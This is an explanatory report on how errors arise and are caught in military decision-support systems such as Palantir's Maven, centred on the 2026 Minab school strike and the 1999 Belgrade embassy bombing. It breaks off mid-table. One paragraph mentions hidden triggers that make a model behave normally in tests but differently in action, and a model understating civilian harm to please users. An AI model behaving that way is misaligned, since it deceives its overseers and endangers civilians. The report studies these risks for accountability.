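# Error handling in military decision-support systems: who detects, reports and corrects mistakes

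## What military decision-support systems do and how they go wrong

A military decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to people, who then decide. It does not itself release a weapon. Some handle supply, maintenance or personnel. Others help a headquarters find and rank possible targets and plan attacks, where a mistake can kill civilians.

Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, a person must still act on the output before a weapon is used. Most of the protection against a wrong output therefore depends on what that person knows, how much time they have and whether they can refuse.

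*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran largely on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same figures always produce the same answer, and an engineer can read the formula. Newer systems learn from data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report by Arthur Holland Michel, explains that a learned model identifies a missile by how closely it matches objects labelled "missile" in the training data. Nobody wrote the rule down, so it is hard to predict which objects the model will misidentify.

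The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a program of record, which means it has a settled place in the defence budget. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report this in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, and describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting. Maven gives its users a common intelligence picture, but it does not plan missions or keep aircraft out of each other's way.

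Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, other sensor data and existing intelligence records. Image-recognition models mark possible vehicles, launchers and buildings, and the results appear on a shared map. Intelligence analysts search and check the map, targeting staff use it to prepare proposals, and commanders see what the staff have selected. Wood and colleagues give more detail on another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Users can set rules for alerts and ask it questions in plain English. Much of this comes from Palantir's own description, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

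*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case that shows how much such a tool can do between human decisions. People make every choice, but they choose among options the software presents. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area, and it returns a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan that uses only the aircraft already overhead. That plan involves a munition with a larger blast, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

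### From intelligence record to strike

In US practice, a planned strike goes through roughly eight steps. Staffs often combine some of them, and when the target is moving, they may have only minutes to complete the whole sequence.

1. Intelligence record. An intelligence analyst enters a place in a database: where it is, what it is used for and what the evidence is.
2. Nomination. A targeting analyst assembles a file on the place and proposes it as a target.
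3. Vetting. Other intelligence analysts check that the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate.
4. Validation. The commander's targeting staff check that striking the vetted target is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. They also compare it with the no-strike list.
5. Legal review. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in US forces, advises on whether the target is a lawful one and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
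6. Approval. A commander with authority over that kind of strike accepts or rejects it.
7. Strike. An aircrew, drone crew or missile crew releases the weapon.
8. Damage assessment. Analysts study images and reports from after the strike and judge what the weapon did.

The no-strike list is the register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. It protects only the places somebody has entered in it. Positive identification is a separate safeguard that requires reasonable certainty, before anyone fires, that the target is a legitimate military one. A drone crew with a camera on the building can look again, but a crew that fires a long-range missile at a set of coordinates usually cannot, so its certainty can be no more reliable than the information on file.

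Damage assessment can miss a misidentified target, because an analyst can correctly report that the weapon destroyed the building without anyone checking whether the record was right about what the building was.

The eight steps of the targeting process are not eight independent checks. If the vetting analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same database entry, an error in that entry makes all three checks fail. This is a common-cause error. Decision-support systems can add to the problem. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that militaries could use them at every step of the targeting process, and the ICRC warns about merging several steps into one system when each step used to have a person. The user may then be able only to approve or reject a finished plan.

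### Where errors arise

An error is an output or record that is factually wrong or unfit for the decision it informs, whether or not it causes harm. Errors can enter a decision-support system at five places. Distinguishing these places is useful because different people can see and correct the errors at each one. The examples below are invented.

Some errors come from the source data. For example, an analyst might record a building as a military fuel store, and nobody updates the entry after the army leaves and a bakery moves in. The software then displays the outdated entry exactly as recorded. A similar outdated record appears in accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

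Other errors arise in the model. AI systems tend to fail where conditions differ meaningfully from their training data, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists among the main limits of AI decision support. For example, a detector trained on desert images and then used during a wheat harvest might label a combine harvester a howitzer because its long unloading pipe is swung out.

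Third, errors can arise in the connections between systems, even when each system works. Suppose the nightly transfer of the no-strike list fails on Monday. On Thursday the targeting map still shows Monday's list, so it is missing a clinic that an aid organisation reported on Tuesday.

The display can also hide gaps in the data. A map might mark a building "no civilians detected" in the same green type whether the system searched recent images and found nobody or had no recent images to search. The underlying data may record which of these happened, but the officer cannot see that on the screen.

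Finally, people can misuse a sound output. For example, a tool might rank places where a drone should look next, and a short-handed night shift might read the ranking as a list of targets to strike. Time pressure makes this worse, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

An error in one function usually spreads to later ones. If a detector labels a harvester as a howitzer, the supposed howitzer becomes a marker on the map, then an entry in a ranked list, then the subject of a strike plan with its own damage estimate. Each product looks more finished than the one before. The ICRC uses Holland Michel's term "cascading errors" for mistakes that carry through all later functions. It adds that machine learning is prone to kinds of failure that no one can anticipate in testing.

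An enemy can also deliberately cause errors at almost any of the five places. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe corrupted training data, false sensor signals and hidden triggers that make a model behave normally in tests but differently in action. They also list failures that can occur without an enemy, such as a model understating expected civilian harm because its users would prefer a low figure. Their evidence for these technical failures comes from experiments with advanced AI models, which show that the failures are possible but not how often they occur in the field.

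Much can go wrong without any fault in the software. The first US directive on autonomy in weapons, from 2012, listed causes of failure that included human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications, as well as coding errors and cyber attacks. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the list at the time.

The loss of a British Tornado jet in March 2003, described in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, had several of these causes at once. Two days into the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a US Patriot air-defence battery classified the jet as an incoming missile, the crew fired on its recommendation, and both men aboard died. The Patriot is a weapon system, but in this case its computer advised and people made the decision. The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications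 equipment was still on its way from the United States. The electronic identification of friendly aircraft also failed. Either a better classification rule or the timely arrival of the communications equipment might have prevented the loss.

### False alarms and misses

A detection tool can raise a false alarm, by reporting something that is not there, or miss something that is. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If the tool marks an object only when the match is very close, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real objects.

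False alarms and misses harm different people, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two errors. If a tool that looks for rocket launchers mistakes a timber lorry for one, the driver may die. If it misses a real launcher, the rockets may kill soldiers or civilians on the other side. For a tool that looks for schools and hospitals, a miss is the error that exposes the people inside to attack, while a false alarm may only protect an empty building.

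The probability threshold for striking a suspected target depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *F* the harm from striking something that is not a target, and *M* the harm from leaving a real target alone. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from striking and *p* × *M* from holding back, so striking does less expected harm only when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, *p* has to exceed 90 per cent.

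The formula can help a designer decide when a tool should alert its user, but it cannot justify an attack. A figure of "85 per cent" on the screen measures how well an object matches a model, which may not be the true probability in that place on that day. The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, however valuable the result might seem, and the ICRC insists that a technical indicator can never replace a person's judgement that a target is lawful.

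How often a target appears matters as much as the quality of the tool that detects it. Brookings cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, for the first 30 days of the 2003 war. Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in that time, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose a classifier recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 50 alarms, and 41 of them, more than four in five, would be false.

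Misses are harder to catch than false alarms, which appear on the screen where somebody can question them. An officer who checks every item on a target list will not find a hospital that is missing from the map, so finding misses takes a separate search with other sources.

### Four tasks, and the people who can perform them

Handling an error involves four tasks: detecting it, reporting it to someone who can act, finding its causes, and correcting both the fault and whatever depends on it. In the bakery case, someone has to notice the ovens, and the report has to reach the database's owner. Someone then has to find out why the entry was not updated. Finally, the entry, its copies, and any target file based on it have to be corrected.

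US policy already defines terms for part of error handling. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" as preparation, detection, analysis, remediation and recovery, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The definition of incident response does not include reporting. It is also tied to degraded performance and to lost or leaked data, so it arguably does not cover a system that accurately displays an outdated record.

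The table shows who can see which errors under the usual American division of labour. Exact powers vary by command and contract.

| Person | Errors they may see | What they can do themselves | What they need others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Old or conflicting records; a label that does not fit the image | Amend or flag their own entries; hold back a nomination | Correcting copies in other databases; changing the model |
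| Operator or weapon crew | Odd outputs; display faults; a scene that differs from the briefing | Disregard an output; hold fire and ask for a check | Changing the software or the target list |
| Commander | Thin evidence, if the staff show it; a target that does not serve the mission | Refuse or delay a strike; suspend use of the tool in the command | Repairing the model or another agency's data |
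| Lawyer | Weak grounds for calling a place military; a doubtful estimate of civilian harm | Advise against the strike; ask for more evidence | Stopping the strike, which is the commander's decision |
| Tester | Patterns of error over many trial cases | Report results; advise against release | Withdrawing a system already in use |
| Vendor | Software faults; model errors in any logs it may read | Prepare a repair | Permission to install it; knowledge of what happened in the field |
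| Investigator | The whole chain, after the event | Collect records, question witnesses, recommend changes | Ordering the changes |
| People on the ground | What a building is and who is in it; the harm a strike did | Tell aid groups, journalists or the military, if they can reach them | Any change to records, software or plans |

The people who know about an error rarely have the authority to correct it. The baker knows more about the building than anyone in the headquarters but has the least power over the record. The commander can stop the strike within seconds, but has no reason to do so unless the staff report doubts, and stopping one strike leaves the entry in the database for the next user. The vendor has engineers who could retrain a faulty detector, but it may never learn that the detector mistook a harvester for a howitzer, because the images and the outcome are secret.

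Some of these barriers exist for good reason. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against a vendor changing or disabling a tool in wartime, but a vendor who finds a fault must also get an official's approval before fixing it in the field.

CSET proposes that each unit have a "responsible AI officer" who documents system flaws and user mistakes and reports incidents to a higher authority, much as military safety officers already do for accidents. An analyst or operator could then report problems to that officer. The proposal does less for people outside the unit, such as the baker.

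### Which rules reach these systems

The main US policy on autonomy in the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It sets guidelines to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (FAS, 2012). The department revised the directive on 25 January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the revision did not radically change the policy, and it also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems such as remotely operated armed drones. It still excludes cyber capabilities (DefenseScoop, 2023).

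The directive is thus written for weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action for a commander. On their reading, it excludes much of what Maven does. The directive would cover a detection model aboard an armed drone, because the model would be part of a weapon system, but not the same model on an analyst's workstation, although both might lead to the same strike.

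The law of armed conflict still applies when attacks involve software outside the directive, because it binds the people who plan, approve and carry out those attacks. The ICRC considers that a commander who relied solely on one system's output to judge a target lawful would be unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information. That duty applies to the commander's decision, but does not cover how an agency should test a ranking tool or whom it should inform when the tool fails.

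NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, required the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, the law and policy site Just Security described the update as pending. No public report of its release had appeared by early October, so the January 2023 version is the latest publicly known.

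Proposals for the update differ. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want it to cover decision support explicitly, with a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. The Just Security article argues for tighter definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul. Bondar and Mande, in the CSIS paper, would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to software that directs weapons, but it is unclear whether this would include tools like Maven. Their definition still requires that the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a tool that only makes recommendations. Yet they also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include such a tool.

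Congress may legislate on military AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June. The draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, meaning incidents in which someone caught the error or it did no harm. At that stage the text was a committee proposal and had no legal force.

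## How outdated data reaches a target list: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US targeting data still listed the building as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps site, although it had been a school for about ten years and an American analyst had noted changes there in 2019.

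Satellite images, videos and the names of the dead establish much of what happened on the ground. Events inside the US military are less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its findings and almost every detail comes from anonymous current and former officials. The fullest accounts are two Bloomberg articles that also ran in the Los Angeles Times. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* traces the intelligence record. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* covers the planning of the attack and draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

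Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths and later at least 175, while a CNN report carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* put the toll at 182. The count with the clearest basis comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and estimated a total of 157 to 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). EFE's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives a similar count of 156 people, made up of 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

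Bloomberg's sources say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, a number the Associated Press could not verify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite photos showed blast damage to at least five buildings in the Guard compound next door, so the school was one of several buildings struck in an attack on a real base.

### The building changed and its record did not

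The school stood on land that had once belonged to the compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the compound to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Amnesty International's image analysis, cited by Military Times, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg judged from commercial images that the separation was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

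An analyst looking at a single picture could still have taken the school for another building on a base. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers. Neither fact makes a school a lawful target, and experts told the Washington Post that its position beside the compound did not make it one.

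Sources disagree about how the target record classified the building. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or the intelligence about the right one had been wrong. In the first case the record might be correct and the aim faulty, while in the second the missiles would have hit the building the planners chose. Later accounts support the second explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that the military had preliminarily attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. Bloomberg's sources said the building's classification as a Guard facility had not been corrected, and a US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the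 building was a school.

### A remark in an unconnected system

In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site. The analyst wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool, but it had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody passed the remark to military commanders, and staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without updating the database.

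The accounts of the remark differ slightly. Bloomberg's sources say that the analyst commented on changes at the site. According to Bloomberg's summary, The New York Times reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The difference affects how serious the lapse was, because a note about new walls should have led someone to look again, while a note that the building was a school was reason enough to move it from the target list to the no-strike list.

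The New York Times also reported that targeting staff were using images last updated seven years earlier. Those images would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the pitch were already visible in commercial pictures. Newer images alone might therefore not have been enough. Somebody also had to compare them with older ones, or ask whether the record of the building's use was still accurate.

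### MIDB and MARS

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and comes under the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. People often have to enter changes by hand. Current US targeting doctrine, a non-public document that Bloomberg reviewed, treats MIDB as the authoritative source of general military intelligence worldwide and as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists.

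If MIDB lists a school as a naval facility, the school can appear among the possible targets and be missing from the list that should protect it. A planner who compares the two lists finds no conflict because both rely on the same record, which is the simplest form of the common-cause error.

The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which would automate more of the work. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Six years later both systems are in use, the move to MARS is years behind schedule, and authoritative targeting data still depends on MIDB. At least two other systems in which analysts record remarks on images have historically not been connected to MIDB. According to the doctrine, revised in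 April 2026, "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting.

MARS would not necessarily have saved the school. Faster processing helps only with information that reaches the database, and the 2019 remark was stored elsewhere. To capture it, a better database would have needed a link to the analyst's tool, or a person whose job was to copy remarks into the database.

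On paper, a system assigns that job. Each possible target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and an agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the Minab entry probably belonged to either Centcom's intelligence staff or the DIA. The same person thought the volume of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working inside Centcom.

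Much of the delay comes from the number of entries to check. A team that rechecked 20 entries each working day would need 250 working days, about a year, to get through 5,000, and by then its first checks would be a year old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand.

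In both cases the major effort came when a war was near or already under way. Between crises, an entry can go unreviewed for years. A former senior defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. For a country with thousands of entries, most of the checking then falls in the weeks when staff have the least time for it.

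### Why vetting was optional

Target vetting is the step best suited to catching a record like this one, because reviewers look at any new images and any disagreement over what a target is. But the doctrine calls vetting an "optional process", which a commander may start once the command has assembled its target list.

The doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding to prioritise and strike a target, and it also lets them judge whether this extra check is worth the time. That discretion makes sense for a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, but it is much harder to defend for a building that has been on file for years. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

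It is unclear whether Centcom vetted the school building as a target. Bloomberg reported that Centcom did vet targets in the run-up to the war, but three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. If Centcom vetted the Minab entry, the reviewers missed both the 2019 remark and the evidence in the images. If it did not, it skipped an optional check designed to catch this kind of error.

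CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and had approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources cited in the network's report on KEYT attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), drawing on the same CNN reporting, adds that the alerts were built into the software staff use to develop targets and repeatedly indicated that the intelligence needed fresh verification. If these anonymous accounts are right, the software detected the outdated data, but commanders did not act on the warnings.

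### From the database to the first-day list

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the order left less time to settle the target list. The Washington Post reported that staff had also added hundreds of locations to the list in the preceding weeks, though it is not clear whether the school was among them.

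The Guard's naval arm was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site was entered into Maven, still classified as a Guard facility, and Maven eventually recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Maven gave planners suggested targets, precise coordinates and an order of priority. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

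The recommendation then went through human review. Admiral Cooper said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that software made this one. But people later in the process received the same classification as those at the start. A lawyer who is told that a school is a naval facility can apply the law correctly and still approve the strike, and a Tomahawk crew never sees the building.

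Centcom's civilian-harm team might have asked who was at the Minab site, since its reviews involve mapping a target's civilian surroundings, estimating who is there and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. No member of the team examined the site, which officials in the inquiry blamed on staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations.

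Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-protection team from 10 people to 1. Across several such teams in the Pentagon, headcount fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the wider programme, set up in 2022, had employed about 200 people, and that Centcom got a handful of posts back during the war. Sources disagree on the date of the cuts. Military Times places them in February 2026, while NPR, in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), says Hegseth drastically scaled back the Pentagon's civilian-protection office soon after he took charge in 2025.

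The cuts also affected the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there, and that the centre stopped work on updating it after Hegseth reduced its staff. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, but he is one of the few insiders to have spoken on the record.

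The staffing cuts removed a late chance to find the error in the Minab record, but they did not cause it. The record had been wrong since about 2016, and the programme did not correct it when it was fully staffed. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site.

### Humans or AI

Within days of the strike, critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) disputed this suspicion in the news outlet Semafor, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign.

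They argue that people made the original mistake. The US had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, whereas AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving ones. Analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the targeting database. Software might have done better, since comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official similarly told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

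Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

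These accounts are mostly compatible. Semafor's sources explain how the wrong record arose, and Bloomberg's explain why it remained uncorrected until the strike. Maven cannot have caused a database error from about 2016. But staff who believe that software is checking the age of the data have less reason to check it themselves, even when the software does all that its makers promised. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff trusted the tool to perform a check that nobody has shown it was meant to perform.

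The two accounts conflict over the last days before the strike. Semafor's sources said that human reviewers would have checked the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours and sent any oddities for closer study with image-analysis software. They were describing normal practice, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested that study for this site. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry and describe a schedule under unusual pressure. Their account is the better evidence on this point, although it is also anonymous and the report behind it is still secret.

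"AI" also refers to several things here. Maven combines more than 150 data feeds, and the US version includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. None of the reporting establishes that Claude or an image-recognition model misidentified the school. The stronger criticism is about how people used the whole system. The system turned an old entry into a recommended target within minutes, and some of its users assumed that it had checked the entry before recommending the target.

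### What the Pentagon knew, and what it has released

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to officials in the inquiry. A US official told the Associated Press that the military knew at once that it had struck targets nearby, but needed time to verify that one of them was a school. By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that the US was likely responsible. President Trump suggested that month that Iran might have fired the missile, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

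The military normally studies a strike in three stages, and it completed the first two for Minab within a week. These answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, which it apparently did in Minab. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence to work out what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN's sources, that commanders had not ordered this stage by early July. One source said the third stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when a leaked DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

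That independent investigation began in March. Fox News reported Hegseth's announcement that a general from outside Centcom would lead it. The general's findings went to Centcom in April and stayed there for review. CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" what the investigators learned from their interviews, so only a few officers could see it. Commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information to look for the same error in other targets.

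In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished. By June senators were trying to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, again citing anonymous sources, described a plan to delay publication until after the elections. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both included provisions to force the report's release.

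The Pentagon did not publish its conclusions before the elections. On 27 November, EFE reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed them and that Washington had not acknowledged carrying out the attack. The conclusions were still not public on 4 December 2026, nine months after the strike.

### Belgrade, 1999

The US had previously bombed a building because of bad location data. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, explained the error in open testimony to the House intelligence committee that July.

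The CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. It had the street address but no coordinates, so an officer estimated them from maps, using a land-navigation method too imprecise for bombing. The estimated coordinates were those of the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters. A check against protected sites did not expose the mistake because the military and intelligence databases still showed the embassy at the location it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered it in the targeting data.

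Later reviewers checked the proposal against information from the same analysis and databases, a process Tenet described as circular. They could confirm that the paperwork was consistent, but not that the building was the right one.

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement headquarters and raised this with colleagues and working-level staff at the task force running the strikes, but the bombing went ahead. He had not suspected that the building was an embassy, which may have made his warning seem less urgent than it was.

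In Belgrade, planners had the right target in mind but the wrong location, and an outdated database did not reveal the error. In Minab, they had the intended location but an outdated belief about what stood there. In both cases, someone noticed something but could not get it to anyone with the power to act. The person in 1999 tried by telephone, and the one twenty years later used an unconnected piece of software. The government's handling afterwards differed more. Tenet testified in public within eleven weeks of the Belgrade bombing.

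### Where someone could have corrected the record

According to the published accounts, people had at least eight chances to correct the Minab record or stop it from leading to a strike. The later chances existed only if the anonymous sources are right.

1. **New walls and entrances, about 2015 to 2017.** The agency responsible for the entry, probably the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff, could have compared new images with old ones and changed the classification.
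2. **The remark of 2019.** The analyst, or the colleague who reportedly heard about it, could have told the entry's owner. The agencies that ran the two systems could have linked them.
3. **The later reviews.** Any analyst who returned to the building could have searched for it online, found the school and updated MIDB.
4. **The no-strike list.** The staff who maintained it could have added the school, which would have put the two lists in open conflict.
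5. **The warnings about old intelligence.** Senior commanders could have held back the flagged targets until analysts had verified them again.
6. **Vetting.** Centcom's commander could have required a fresh check, with current images, of every fixed target planned for the first day.
7. **Entry into Maven.** Centcom's targeting staff could have looked up the date of the underlying intelligence themselves, or asked Palantir whether the software did so.
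8. **Final review.** The civilian-harm team could have examined the site if commanders had involved it. The lawyers and the approving commander could have asked what evidence showed the building's current use.

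## Testing before use: what it can and cannot reveal

None of the eight chances to correct the Minab record was a test of the software. Militaries test decision-support systems before relying on them, and a good test can show how often a detector mistakes a harvester for a howitzer. Tests are much less likely to expose an outdated record, because testers usually check whether the software handles its data correctly, so a tool that displays a wrong entry exactly as recorded will pass.

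### Developmental testing, operational testing and legal review

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. The military office buying it runs the tests, usually with the vendor. For an image detector, most of the data are pictures that people have already labelled. The engineers train the model on some and hold back the rest for testing. The buying office uses the results to decide whether to repair the design or move on to trials with troops. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives American programmes guidance on this stage.

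In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Each US service has its own test organisation to run these trials. A small Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the most important ones and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The trials are meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. CBS News reports that, by law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's sign-off. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the test procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

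Software has no production line, so it lacks the natural checkpoint that a production decision provides for a missile. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026, two months before the Pentagon made it a program of record. By September it had more than 100,000 users.

Before a state adopts a new weapon, government lawyers study what it does, how forces intend to use it and what the tests found. They then advise whether the state may lawfully adopt it, sometimes with conditions. This review is separate from the advice a judge advocate gives on a single strike. The lawyers depend on the testers because they cannot judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it fails to do so.

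Developmental and operational tests reveal different errors. Testing a model on held-back images can reveal that it confuses harvesters with howitzers, but only if the images include harvesters. Only a trial with live connections is likely to show that the no-strike list failed to update overnight. An exercise with a short-handed night shift might show that users read a search ranking as a strike list. But if the database still lists a bakery as the fuel store it used to be, none of these tests will catch the error when testers use that database as their answer key. They need ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the system, which is hard to get for a building in enemy territory.

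CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a model or system may not reflect how well it performs in operations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from machine-learning research do not suit defence programmes, because the government is separate from the organisations that develop the systems. A tester without access to the training images, for example, cannot tell whether the test images are really new to the model.

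### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Three measures describe a detector better than a single accuracy figure:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of other objects that the tool correctly leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the tool responds to each type of object. Precision also depends on how common targets are, and it is the figure an officer most needs when looking at an alert.

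Suppose a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
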